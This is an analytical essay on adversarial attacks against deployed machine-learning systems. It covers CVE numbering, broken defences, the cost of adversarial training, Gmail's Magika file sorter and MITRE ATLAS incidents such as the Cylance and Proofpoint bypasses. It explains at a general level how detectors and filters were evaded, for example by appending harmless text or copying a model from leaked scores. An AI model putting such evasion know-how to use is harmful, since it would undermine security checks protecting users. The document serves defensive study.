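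The reluctant analysts preferred to treat it as a weakness, a general type of mistake listed separately in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). The CWE already had an entry, CWE-1039, for systems that handle adversarial inputs badly, and according to Cisco, the list's editors updated it as an AI-related weakness in 2024. Developers can learn from such an entry what to avoid, but a security team cannot learn from it which of its own systems are affected.

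Assigning a vulnerability number to each trained model would allow more specific advice. Spring and colleagues considered a T-shirt whose printed pattern hid the wearer from two popular object detectors. A company that relied on one of these detectors could require uniforms or switch to infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is much harder to make than a printed shirt. But all trained models were vulnerable to an attacker who knew their defences, so every new model would have an unfixed flaw listed against it from the start. Researchers might then stop sharing their models. The approach looks more practical when one company controls the whole product, as with CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Face ID that Apple fixed by improving the models behind it.

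Academics and security staff also followed different customs. Security researchers usually tell a vendor about a flaw and wait for a fix before they publish, while researchers in adversarial machine learning published attacks without warning anyone. Academics used "threat model" to mean a mathematical statement of what an attacker can do, while security staff used it to mean the results of an investigation into what attackers actually do.

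Giving each vulnerability a number would not have produced a fix. Spring and colleagues imagined companies learning exactly which of their systems were vulnerable and having "nothing for anyone to do about it", then admitted that this was overly dramatic. A system's owner could still decide whether using it was worth the risk. The interviews by Mink and colleagues give little sign that anyone had made that decision about the models discussed.

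The CVE Program has not fully settled which AI cases deserve a CVE number. Its AI working group ran a survey on the question, which gave "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025). By October the group had drafted guidance, and it told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends that view. It argues that a CVE number should help users find and fix a particular flaw, whereas all models are susceptible to adversarial inputs. It compares a model to a database that returns private records because a badly written website passed on a malicious query. The database worked as designed, and the website needs fixing. NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberate backdoors, because a backdoor exists in a specific file that users can identify and replace.

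The comparison is less convincing for a malware detector or a face scanner. Programmers know how to make a website reject malicious database queries, but they have no equally reliable way to recognise an adversarial example. When the model is itself the security check, the application around it may have no other information to rely on. NVIDIA also publishes its own models, so it has an interest in where the numbers are assigned.

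The CVE list contains few attacks on models. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used a group of AI agents to sort about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025. The agents classed about 670 (0.52%) as adversarial attacks on AI, and about twice as many as traditional flaws in the software and other components used to build AI systems. The count of 670 is uncertain, because wrongly including just one in every 200 unrelated entries would produce about 640 false cases.

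The entries that do fit the system look like ordinary bugs. One record, reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, concerns GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. An attacker could use prompt injection to access the contents of private discussions. The record lists the affected versions, and an administrator can fix the problem by installing a later one.

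## Were there defences that companies could have used?

Companies had few effective defences against evasion of deep networks, but they could have used simpler measures against poisoning, and around their models, years earlier. Bursztein wrote in 2018 that no effective defence existed for attacks on deep networks, and two years later CERT/CC knew of no practical solution. Both were largely right about evasion. The lack of working defences may explain why companies built so few, and a company was not slow if it had nothing to adopt.

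### Defences that passed their own tests

In 2018, ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted nine papers proposing defences that had no mathematical proof but supposedly withstood an attacker who knew the whole model. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of these defences completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for the six, and to 55% for the seventh.

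All seven defences had made adversarial examples harder to find without getting rid of them. A gradient-based attack calculates which small changes to the input would increase the model's error, then makes them. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight levels before the network sees it. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero, the attack fails and the model looks robust. But a slightly larger change, still within the limit, can push some pixels to the next level and fool the network as before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can find such a change by ignoring the rounding when calculating the gradient. Other defences hid the gradient by adding randomness, or by passing the input through so many repeated calculations that the derivatives became useless.

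A failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works, since a stronger one may still succeed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed some signs that a test has overstated a defence's strength: a one-step attack does better than a many-step one, random guessing finds errors that gradient-based attacks miss, or an attack fails even with no limit on how much it can change the input. Anyone testing a defence could have made these checks from 2018 on.

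Researchers improved their tests of new defences after 2017, when almost none faced adaptive attacks. The share that did rose to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues also attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and got past every one, although almost all of the papers presenting them had included adaptive attacks. Many of those papers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. Their own attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones in the original papers.

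The thirteen defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so the results don't give a failure rate for all defences. But results were reported for every defence chosen, and the researchers behind twelve of them agreed that the attacks worked. Some of the new defences were also meant to strengthen adversarial training, but many such combinations were weaker than adversarial training alone, so a company that added one of these defences could have made its system easier to attack.

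Faulty tests still got through peer review in 2024. A leading security conference accepted a defence called SABRE, even though its published results showed a speech model scoring 83.6% accuracy on ordinary recordings and 95.7% under attack, when an attack should not make a model more accurate. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) corrected one line of the test code and ran a longer attack, and the defence's accuracy fell to 0%. SABRE's developers released three revised versions, and Carlini broke each of them with a similarly small change. When Carlini gave the language model GPT-4 a checklist and pictures from the SABRE paper, it identified two of the impossible results.

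By 2025 researchers had broken more than 50 published defences, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). Even getting a defence to run was difficult. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) started from 211 defence papers with public code and ended with 40 whose code could reproduce the results. An engineer who picked a promising defence in 2019 would probably have picked one that somebody broke within a year or two, and would have had no easy way to tell beforehand.

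### Adversarial training and its price

The two ICLR defences that did not hide their gradients both used adversarial training. The stronger one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, when an attacker could change each pixel by about 3% of its range. Adversarial training solves two problems, one inside the other:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

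Here θ stands for the numbers inside the model, E is the average over the training examples, S is the set of allowed changes and L measures how wrong the answer is. The inner problem is to find, as an attacker would, the allowed change δ that increases L the most for the current model. In the outer problem, the defender adjusts θ so that L stays small even with this change. The search starts again after each adjustment, because the new θ may have made other changes more damaging.

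This is expensive because the attacker's problem comes up again for every batch of examples. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, count the passes through the network, forward to get an answer and backward to get the derivatives. Ordinary training needs one of each per batch. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack needs eleven of each. A one-step attack cuts that to two, but the model may learn to resist only that particular attack. Teymourian and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with a common small network:

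| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy against the one-step attack | Accuracy against a strong set of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 8.7% | 0% |
| One-step | 85.2% | 86.0% | 0% |
| Ten-step | 79.2% | 54.6% | 46.5% |
| SORA (an improved one-step method) | 79.7% | 54.0% | 44.0% |

The model trained on the simple one-step attack looks best when tested only with that attack. It is slightly more accurate under that attack than on ordinary images, which is one of the warning signs that should have stopped SABRE.

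Adversarial training can take less extra time than the number of passes suggests. In *Ignition Phase* (2025), one run through the training data took 19 seconds normally and 124 seconds with a twenty-step attack. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a method that attacks only some of the training examples. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, it cut training from 37 minutes to 16 and made the model more robust than full adversarial training did. Saving 21 minutes of computing would not have been a reason for a company to go without a defence. The extra computing time does matter for large models, and *Generalist++* (2025) reports that it still limits adversarial training on large image collections.

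The loss of accuracy is harder to avoid. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary models. Papers on robust models rarely make this comparison, so a manager who read that a defended model was 84% accurate could not tell whether the defence had lowered accuracy by two points or ten. The table gives the results for small changes to every pixel. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and attackers in the ImageNet tests could change each pixel only half as much.

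| Image collection | Best ordinary model | Most robust model, ordinary images | Most robust model, under attack | Average loss against a similar ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

The last column is approximate for the two CIFAR collections, because many of the robust networks had no exact ordinary counterpart. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the figures are for the state of the art at that time. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 47% to 75% in six years, and the average ImageNet model's accuracy on ordinary images rose from 63% in 2019 to 77% in 2024.

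The break-even rule given earlier, p > a / (a + b), shows when adversarial training is worth the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. If the best ordinary ImageNet model always failed under attack, a company that replaced it with the most robust one would lose 12.2 points on ordinary images and gain about 62 on attacked ones. The switch would be worthwhile only if more than 16% of the company's inputs were attacked. But if an error on an attacked input did a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold would fall to 0.2%. A company sorting holiday photos therefore had good reason to refuse adversarial training, but it might have been worthwhile for a company checking faces at a border.

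Adversarial training would still have protected the border agency only against the changes it trained for. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), such training does not carry over to other kinds of attack, and no defence yet is robust in practice, provably robust and usable at scale. More computing power alone will not solve this. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that matching human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors then available. Human accuracy is only about 90%, because some of the altered pictures no longer show what their labels say. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call resistance to small changes a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade, and consider the equivalent problems for language models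 even harder.

### Simpler defences that companies already had

Companies have more time to defend against poisoning. A mail filter has to judge a message within seconds, but a company can inspect new training data for days and test the retrained model before anyone uses it. Companies could read about data cleaning from 2008, after the SpamBayes experiment, and about Bursztein's other measures by 2018. All of these defences have known gaps, and none had been subjected to anything like the adaptive attacks that broke the image defences. But they cost little, and even an imperfect limit on how many reports one account can file makes mass poisoning harder.

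Some changes to the model were cheap too, if the defender knew what attackers did. Malware writers often pad a malicious file with material from harmless programs, much as spammers add "meeting" and "thanks". Microsoft's answer was a monotonic model, in which adding a feature can raise a file's score but never lower it:

if x′ contains every feature of x, then f(x′) ≥ f(x)

In the spam filter, this would mean banning negative weights. "Meeting" and "thanks" would no longer lower the score, and the pill advert would score 5 however many harmless words the spammer added. A genuine message about a free lunch would lose the benefit of "meeting", so such a model may raise more false alarms. A spammer could still lower the score by misspelling "pills".

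Microsoft used monotonic models in its Defender security product. When researchers showed that text from a computer game could disguise malware from a machine-learning detector, the company said these models were key to preventing that kind of attack. WinBuzz's *Microsoft explains how it defeated the LockerGoga ransomware* reports that Berkeley researchers had explored such models the previous summer and that Microsoft deployed them shortly afterwards. Microsoft would therefore have been using them by 2019, fourteen years after Lowd and Meek measured the same trick against spam filters but within months of the research on malware.

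Microsoft combined several models and other checks in its Defender antivirus software. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes running suspicious files in an isolated machine and giving a further model a record of what they did. Parikh and Treit (2018) presented the Defender team's work on combining models to resist adversarial attacks in *Protecting the Protector*, at the Black Hat security conference. Microsoft says the team retrained its models daily and built them from different kinds of data, so that a file that fooled one might not fool the others. Defender also monitored programs as they ran, so it could catch malware that earlier checks had missed. These are a vendor's accounts of its own product, and they give no figure for how much each layer helped against a determined attacker. They do show that a company with enough reason to act could deploy defences while academics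 were still breaking the defences other academics proposed.

### How Google repaired Gmail's file sorter

Layered defences can also create a weak point, as Milad Nasr and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind found in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025). Gmail checks attachments for signs of known malware, then sorts them by file type and sends each to a scanner for that type. A neural network called Magika did part of the sorting. An attacker who made Magika mistake a PDF for another file type could avoid the PDF scanner without fooling the scanner itself.

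Magika's developers had said openly that they had not designed it to resist attacks. Gmail used it anyway because it was more accurate than the older rules and let specialised scanners examine 11% more files. Google had also published the model, and Gmail ran the same version, so anyone could study its internals. This made a white-box attack practical, although it is usually unrealistic to assume that attackers have such access.

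Nasr and colleagues tested the published Magika model on 1,130 files, ten of each type it recognised. Changing five bytes was enough to make it misclassify 90% of them, though some of the altered files would no longer have opened. For seven common formats, including PDF and Word documents, they then changed only bytes that did not affect how the file worked, and needed 13 changes to reach the same 90% success rate. So few changes were enough partly because Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, however long it is.

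The 90% refers to fooling Magika, not to getting malware through Gmail. The team demonstrated the attack on the whole system with one malicious PDF, which they sent with Google's permission to an account they controlled. It arrived, but they had picked a PDF that popular antivirus programs already missed. They also had to remove its file extension, so it would not have opened normally on some recipients' computers.

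They then looked for a defence, assuming the attacker no longer had Gmail's exact model but could train copies of it. Retraining Magika from a different random starting point and keeping the result private cut the success rate of a ten-byte attack to 35%. Attackers could recover much of the lost success by training several copies and looking for changes that fooled them all. Hiding which parts of the file the model read made this harder but did not prevent it.

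Adversarial training lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when it trained against ten-byte changes, and to below 90% with fifteen-byte changes. When an attacker changed more bytes than the model had trained for, nearly every attack succeeded. Nasr and colleagues abandoned the method because even a small loss of accuracy would affect millions of Gmail users.

One defence scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them, using one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses ten or more. The model learns to recognise scrambled files. A copy trained with a different key learns different patterns, so an attack developed on the copy seldom works on the original. Even an attacker who trained 512 copies and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling takes less than a millionth of a second per file, and Google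 has deployed it in Gmail.

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that having to change fifty bytes is no great obstacle to a malware writer, who can change thousands without harming the program. Changing enough bytes at random also sometimes works. The key gives less protection against someone who tests files directly on Gmail rather than on copies of the file sorter. The builders also tested the defence themselves, which is a reason for caution after so many other defences were broken, although one of the builders, Carlini, had broken many of those. The team aimed only to make the file sorter no longer the weakest part of the system. It probably succeeded, and the simplest step, running a private model instead of the published one, needed no research.

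### What was available in 2018, 2020 and 2023

| | 2018 | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the model to resist evasion | Adversarial training, mainly for small images | Cheaper one-step training that could collapse; monotonic malware detectors in use | More accurate robust models, averaging 76% on ordinary ImageNet pictures |
| Making evasion harder from outside the model | Query limits, less feedback, several detectors, human checks | The same | The same |
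| Limiting poisoning | Data cleaning, limits per user, comparison of old and new models | The same | The same |
| Testing a defence | A list of warning signs | Thirteen worked examples of adaptive attacks | A standard set of attacks and a public leaderboard |

Companies without a robust image classifier in 2018 or 2020 were not late, because no good one was available. By 2023 they could choose from models that had passed a shared test, but the models had drawbacks that gave many companies a reasonable case for not using them. Companies had less excuse in the cases in the second and third rows. A company that put no limit on the public's influence over its training data in 2018 was ignoring published advice, and a working attack had been public for ten years.

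Most of the practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed did nothing to defend against adversarial attacks. Broken defences can't explain this, because few of them had got far enough to be disappointed by one. The failures may have affected them indirectly, through their suppliers. Until about 2020, the makers of software libraries and cloud services had few defences they could safely have switched on for all users.

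## What have attacks on deployed systems actually done?

Whether the shortage of defences mattered depends on how often people attacked these systems and what happened when they did. The fullest public list of attacks is *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of techniques and case studies from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Of the 68 case studies in the July 2026 release, MITRE labels 18 as incidents and 50 as exercises, which are mostly attacks by security researchers or a company's own staff.

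Only six of the 18 incidents resemble the attacks that the surveys asked companies about, in which someone fools a working model or corrupts its training data.

| What happened | Incidents | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Someone fooled a model or corrupted its data | 6 | The chatbot Tay, files on VirusTotal, a Chinese tax office, Californian benefits, phishing pages, a tool for faking identity checks |
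| Someone got in through an ordinary security failure | 7 | Clearview AI, PyTorch, Ray servers, stolen cloud accounts, malware in shared model files, two doctored software tools |
| Someone attacked, copied or misused a language model | 5 | Cases from 2024 to 2026 |

Some cases could go in more than one row. For example, one group in the last row used stolen passwords and also got around a language model's safeguards.

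The AI Incident Database is much larger than ATLAS because it collects AI failures whether or not anyone caused them on purpose. It has numbered at least 898 incidents, since ATLAS cites an entry with that number, but keyword searches by Apruzzese and colleagues in 2022 returned only a handful of reports on adversarial attacks. Only three of the 18 incidents in ATLAS cite an entry in the database: Tay, the stolen cloud accounts and the tool for faking identity checks. The two collections also differ in what they count as an incident. The database reprints a report of researchers getting past Cylance's antivirus software, which MITRE counts as an exercise.

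Neither collection shows how common attacks are. MITRE relies on people to submit cases, and they need permission to share them. *Case Studies Page*, an early version of the catalogue with 11 cases, describes production systems as having "little to no logging and alerting attached to their use", so many victims would have had nothing to submit. The totals will also soon be out of date, because ATLAS has moved to monthly releases (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2026). Most of the cases added since 2023 concern language models.

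### Tay and the VirusTotal files

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to Fortune (2016), pranksters, many from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, drew it into offensive conversations. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages of its own. Microsoft shut it down and apologised. Peter Lee of Microsoft wrote that the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack".

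Lee did not say what the oversight was, so calling Tay a case of poisoning is partly a guess. PCWorld reported that many people believed users told Tay to repeat a phrase and that it then added the phrase to its vocabulary. Users poisoned Tay if it learned the phrases, but if it only repeated them, they misused a feature without corrupting any training data. MITRE, on its early page, states as fact that Tay trained on its conversations.

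Cheap measures would probably have prevented the worst of the harm in either case. Microsoft could have left out the repeating feature. It could also have collected the conversations, retrained Tay on them privately and tested the result before letting it post, much as the Berkeley group had tested new emails for SpamBayes eight years earlier. But then Tay would no longer have learned as it talked, which was the point of the experiment. No loss figure exists, since the harm was to Microsoft's reputation and to the people who received the messages.

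The VirusTotal case is harder to interpret. In 2020 Christiaan Beek's team at the security firm McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that criminals use to lock a victim's files and demand payment. Someone had used a tool to turn one sample into many slightly different files and uploaded them to VirusTotal, a service through which security companies share suspicious files. Several companies began to classify the files as that ransomware, although most of the files would not run.

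MITRE may be right that the files poisoned the data that detection models learn from, but the published account does not show that any model became worse. Every file was a version of real ransomware, so the label was not far wrong, and there is no report of a detector later missing an attack or blocking a legitimate program. Nobody has identified the uploader or the motive, and the uploader could have been testing a tool. This is also the only one of the 18 incidents for which ATLAS cites no published source. The evidence is what McAfee's team told the catalogue's compilers.

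Antivirus companies could have limited any damage with methods they already had. The files' code was between 74% and 98% alike, and all had the same compile time, the timestamp showing when a program was built. A company could have counted such a batch as one example, just as Bursztein advised giving less weight to repeated reports from the same user. It could also have run the files on an isolated machine, as Microsoft was doing by 2017, and seen that most did nothing. There is no loss figure for this case either.

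### The $77 million tax fraud

By far the largest sum MITRE gives for an attack on a model comes from a case in Shanghai. MITRE (2023) cites "losses of over $77 million" from an attack on a foreign tax authority's face-recognition system in a fact sheet, under the question "Why AI Security?" According to ATLAS, two people fraudulently collected that amount through a scheme they began in 2018.

They almost certainly did not. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* gives US$76.2 million as the value of the fake invoices the group produced, based on an article in the Xinhua Daily Telegraph and on prosecutors in Shanghai. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* relies on the same reports but makes the same error, saying the pair "netted" 500 million yuan. The earliest version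 of MITRE's entry named no tax office and gave no sum.

Chinese companies use official tax invoices to prove what they have spent. A business that buys a fake one can claim an expense it never had and so pay less tax. The seller earns a fee and the state loses some tax, but both amounts are much smaller than the figure printed on the invoice. China's standard rate of company tax is 25%. If buyers had used every invoice to reduce their taxable profits, the state would have lost about

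0.25 × $76.2 million ≈ $19 million

The sellers would have earned less than $19 million, since a buyer has no reason to pay more for a fake invoice than it saves in tax. That figure is only an illustration, because some buyers may have used the invoices in other ways, but it is a more sensible guess at the loss than $77 million.

The attackers bought photographs and identity details on the black market, turned the photographs into videos of people nodding and blinking, and passed these off as live video from a phone's camera. Yuan (2021), reporting on a press conference by prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district, describes what appears to be the same case. In that account, the people who beat the face check sold this as a service, helping the invoice fraudsters and also helping others get into apps for payments, security and government business. They were prosecuted for misusing personal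 information. If this is the same case, they probably earned only a small part of what the invoices brought in.

A model that resists small changes to an image would not have stopped the attackers, because they did not need to keep their changes small. The flaw was that the system treated the video as coming from a camera. By 2018 an app could check whether someone had modified the phone it ran on, though a skilled attacker can sometimes hide the modification. The tax office could also have required a second proof of identity, or it could have limited how many invoices a new company could issue, which would have reduced the loss even if every fake face had been accepted.

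### Other attacks on identity checks

A fraud in California caused a much clearer loss. According to MITRE, one man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims between October 2020 and December 2021 and received at least $3.4 million. He got past ID.me, a company that checks identities for the state, by forging driving licences that combined stolen personal details with photographs of himself in wigs, then wearing the same wig for the selfie. ID.me and the state's employment department eventually noticed and told the federal authorities. In May 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

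ID.me's system failed by accepting the forged licences. The face-matching model made no mistake, since the licence and the selfie did show the same man. The obvious remedy would have been to check each licence against the state's records. Comparing every new selfie with earlier ones might also have shown that one man was using many names, although his wigs could have prevented a match. But stricter checks would also have delayed some honest people who had just lost their jobs in the pandemic.

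Getting past a face check does not always yield as much money. The OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) describes a man in Nanjing who bought personal data on 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to get into 23 accounts on a financial platform. He stole 15,996 yuan (roughly $2,200) and was sentenced to four and a half years in prison. Criminals no longer need to make such software themselves. In October 2024, researchers at the security company Cato Networks reported that a group called ProKYC was selling a tool that produces false identity documents and matching videos. MITRE gives no figure for how much ProKYC's customers stole.

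ATLAS also includes the altered phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues studied. According to MITRE, the changed logos fooled the model that compares a page with known brands, but other parts of the detector still flagged the pages. In this case, a defence available at the time, using several detectors instead of one robust model, prevented the harm.

### Cylance's antivirus software

Researchers carried out the best-known attack on a security product. On 18 July 2019 the Australian firm Skylight Cyber announced that it could disguise most malware from Cylance's antivirus software, which relied on a neural network, by adding text from a video game. Microsoft said its monotonic models would help to prevent this attack. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, pointed out that security researchers usually tell the vendor before publishing,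 and Skylight had not.

The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports that the bypass worked on about 85% of the malicious files tested. Cylance found a rate of 50% in its own tests. Either rate would have made the bypass useful to criminals, who could have used it without rewriting their malware or knowing much about the product.

Cylance, which BlackBerry owned, sent its customers a patch within three days. The company said it had added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It called the problem "fully remediated", and SecurityWeek noted that the company had played down the impact. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop Skylight's particular text but thought the remaining features almost certainly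 left enough room for similar tricks. It advised customers to have other products check files as well.

Cylance had less excuse than most companies. Lowd and Meek had shown in 2005 that adding harmless words could defeat a filter, and Berkeley researchers had explored monotonic models for malware in 2018, the year before Skylight's announcement. Cylance's design made this kind of attack easier because a second model, meant to recognise trusted programs, could overrule the main one. A monotonic model with no such override would have stopped the attack, though it might have raised more false alarms. Cylance would probably have found the weakness before release if it had tested its product on known malware with text from harmless programs added.

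Still, the documented harm is slight. Neither MITRE nor the CERT Coordination Center records any criminal use of the method, and no loss figure exists. Cylance had to repair its product quickly and publicly, and its customers were more exposed for at least three days.

### Proofpoint's email filter

In September 2019 Will Pearce and Nick Landers of Silent Break Security presented an attack on Proofpoint, a company that filters email for businesses. The filter wrote its scores into the headers of messages. Pearce and Landers used these scores to train a copy of the filter, then used the copy to find wording that the real filter would score favourably.

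The Proofpoint flaw got a CVE number, unlike most weaknesses in models. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, published on 30 March 2020, lists Proofpoint Email Protection up to 8 September 2019 as affected. The flaw could be given a number because it belonged to a named product and involved an identifiable leak. But NIST classed it as an "Incorrect Comparison", a general programming error, rather than using the existing category for systems that handle adversarial inputs badly. The Cylance flaw also belonged to a named product, but it never got a CVE number.

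Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the severity at 3.7 out of 10. The company argued that the copied score was only an intermediate step in detecting spam and played no part in blocking malware. It added that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that the vast majority of its customers also used a newer system that adjusted scores for each recipient. MITRE says that the researchers' emails went undetected. The two accounts could both be true if the researchers tested an installation that used only the older system, but Proofpoint had an interest in making the flaw sound minor.

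Proofpoint recommended that customers reject mail to addresses that did not exist, so that senders would not get bounced messages containing scores. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers, which the company said would not weaken the filter. Both settings were already available. Bursztein had advised in 2018 against revealing confidence scores, and a customer who followed that advice would have made the copying far harder. Proofpoint left the choice to customers because many of them used the scores to see how the filter was working. No loss figure exists for this case, and nobody has reported criminals using the method.

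### Translation services, phones and cars

In 2020 researchers at Berkeley copied commercial translation services by collecting their output, then used the copies to find sentences that the real services would get wrong. Google Translate and Systran produced vulgar words, changed particular words or dropped whole sentences. The researchers harmed nobody, and it isn't clear who would profit from such errors. Limiting queries would have slowed the copying, but a free public translator has to answer many queries. Researchers at Microsoft found that an attacker could insert a backdoor into the models of 54 Android apps, including apps for recognising banknotes and checking faces. The catalogue records no victims in this case either.

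In some of the exercises, companies attacked their own products, which is evidence that they did not ignore the threat. Palo Alto Networks evaded two of its own detectors for malicious network traffic. Kaspersky's researchers got most of their altered malware past one of the company's models, and Microsoft's red teams attacked an internal cloud service and a new product. But Palo Alto Networks and Kaspersky are security companies, which already had opponents. All three companies also chose which results to make public, so their successes are weak evidence of how secure other companies' models were.

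None of the 68 case studies in ATLAS involves a car, although an altered stop sign was the most common example in academic papers. In the best-known demonstration on a real vehicle, a 2019 test cited by Spring and colleagues, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent used stickers on the road to make a Tesla's driver-assistance system change lanes. Tesla replied that this was not a realistic concern, because a driver can take over at any time.

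That reply assumes an attentive driver, but it would be simpler for a vandal to paint a false lane marking, which would confuse people too. No robust model good enough for the purpose existed in 2019, so Tesla could not have solved the problem by spending money. It could have made the car check lane markings against other evidence, such as the movement of nearby traffic, though nobody has shown that this would have stopped the sticker attack. The test injured no one, and there is no figure for any losses.

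### Failures of ordinary security

In April 2020 Mossab Hussein, a researcher at the security firm spiderSilk, found that anyone could register an account on a private server belonging to Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police forces. The server held the company's source code, passwords for its working systems and keys to storage containing about 70,000 video samples. Correct server settings would have prevented the exposure. MITRE labels this an incident and warns that someone with access to the training data could have made the model misidentify people, but it wrote on its early page about the case that "No Adversarial ML techniques were used".

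The PyTorch library had a similar problem in December 2022. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component that PyTorch's test version needed, and for five days some users' computers installed it instead, which exposed private information. PyTorch's developers announced the problem on 30 December and renamed the component, a repair that, like the attack, had nothing to do with how models learn.

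The same is true of Ray, a program for running AI work on many computers at once, which did not require users to log in. The security company Oligo found that attackers had been stealing information and computing power from other people's Ray servers for at least seven months. A firewall would have kept them out. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, fixed four other flaws but said that the missing login was a design decision, because customers were supposed to run the program on a protected network.

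When interviewers asked about attacks on AI, many practitioners thought first of passwords and cloud security. These cases support them, because an attacker who can break into a server doesn't need to study the model on it.

### What did the delay cost?

The sums of money that appear in these cases measure quite different things:

| Case | Sum | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ray servers | nearly $1 billion | Estimated value of the machines that attackers got into |
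| Shanghai tax office | $76–77 million | Value printed on the fake invoices |
| Californian benefits | at least $3.4 million | Money paid to the fraudster |
| Stolen cloud accounts | up to $46,000 a day | Worst-case bill for the use of one language model |
| Nanjing accounts | about $2,200 | Money stolen |

Only the Californian and Nanjing figures are actual losses from fooling an identity check. They total about $3.4 million, and adding the illustrative $19 million for Shanghai brings that to about $22 million. No loss figure exists for Tay, Cylance, Proofpoint, VirusTotal or the Tesla test.

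Even this total is not the cost of delay, because a company loses nothing by lacking a defence that would have failed. Suppose incident i caused a loss L_i, and a defence available at the time had a probability q_i of preventing it. If the defence would have cost D, including the false alarms and lost accuracy, then going without it cost

(q_1 L_1 + q_2 L_2 + …) − D

Adversarial training would have done almost nothing to stop any of the three frauds, so its q_i is close to zero in each. It defends against small changes to an image, and the fraudsters used real faces, forged documents and swapped videos. These cases therefore give no evidence that companies lost money by not adopting the defences most academic papers proposed.

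Simpler measures, however, would each have had a good chance of preventing some of the losses: checking licences against official records, limiting a new account's invoices and requiring a second proof of identity. Delaying these measures may therefore have cost several million dollars, and possibly more than ten million if the guess about Shanghai is roughly right. Some of that loss came from weak fraud controls in general, since a clerk might have accepted the forged licences too.

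Published research on attacks would have helped most in the cases of Tay, Cylance and Proofpoint, where the harm was embarrassment, hurried repairs and a period of greater exposure to attack. The companies also had to pay the staff who repaired these products, and they may have lost customers who left without saying why.

Actual losses could be much higher than recorded losses. When a bank's model misses a fraudulent payment, the bank will record a fraud, not an evasion attack, and may never learn whether the criminal had tested the model first. Nobody adds up the few seconds each recipient loses to spam that gets past a filter. Three of the 139 practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues described what looked like deliberate attacks on a model, and none of the three cases was well known enough to recognise. Hidden losses like these would mostly fall on companies that already fight spam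 and fraud, and those companies would record them as an ordinary cost of that work.

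## Was the low priority a mistake or a reasonable ranking of risks?

Recorded losses from attacks on models are small, as one would expect if companies had ranked the risk correctly. The fullest argument that they did is *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Edward Raff, Michel Benaroch and Andrew Farris. The paper first circulated in 2023, and a revised version appeared at an AI ethics conference in 2025. Raff did the work at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton and later joined the security company CrowdStrike.

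### The case against robust models

Raff and colleagues recommend that most companies keep the most accurate model they can build and manage the risk of attack in other ways. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on any others. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

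z = A × p

If the ordinary model is right 95% of the time and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, a loss of at most 0.95 points. (This follows from the earlier rule, p > a / (a + b), with a = z and b = A − z.) Few robust models come that close. In Bunzel's comparison of image models, the average loss was between 7.6 and 17.5 points.
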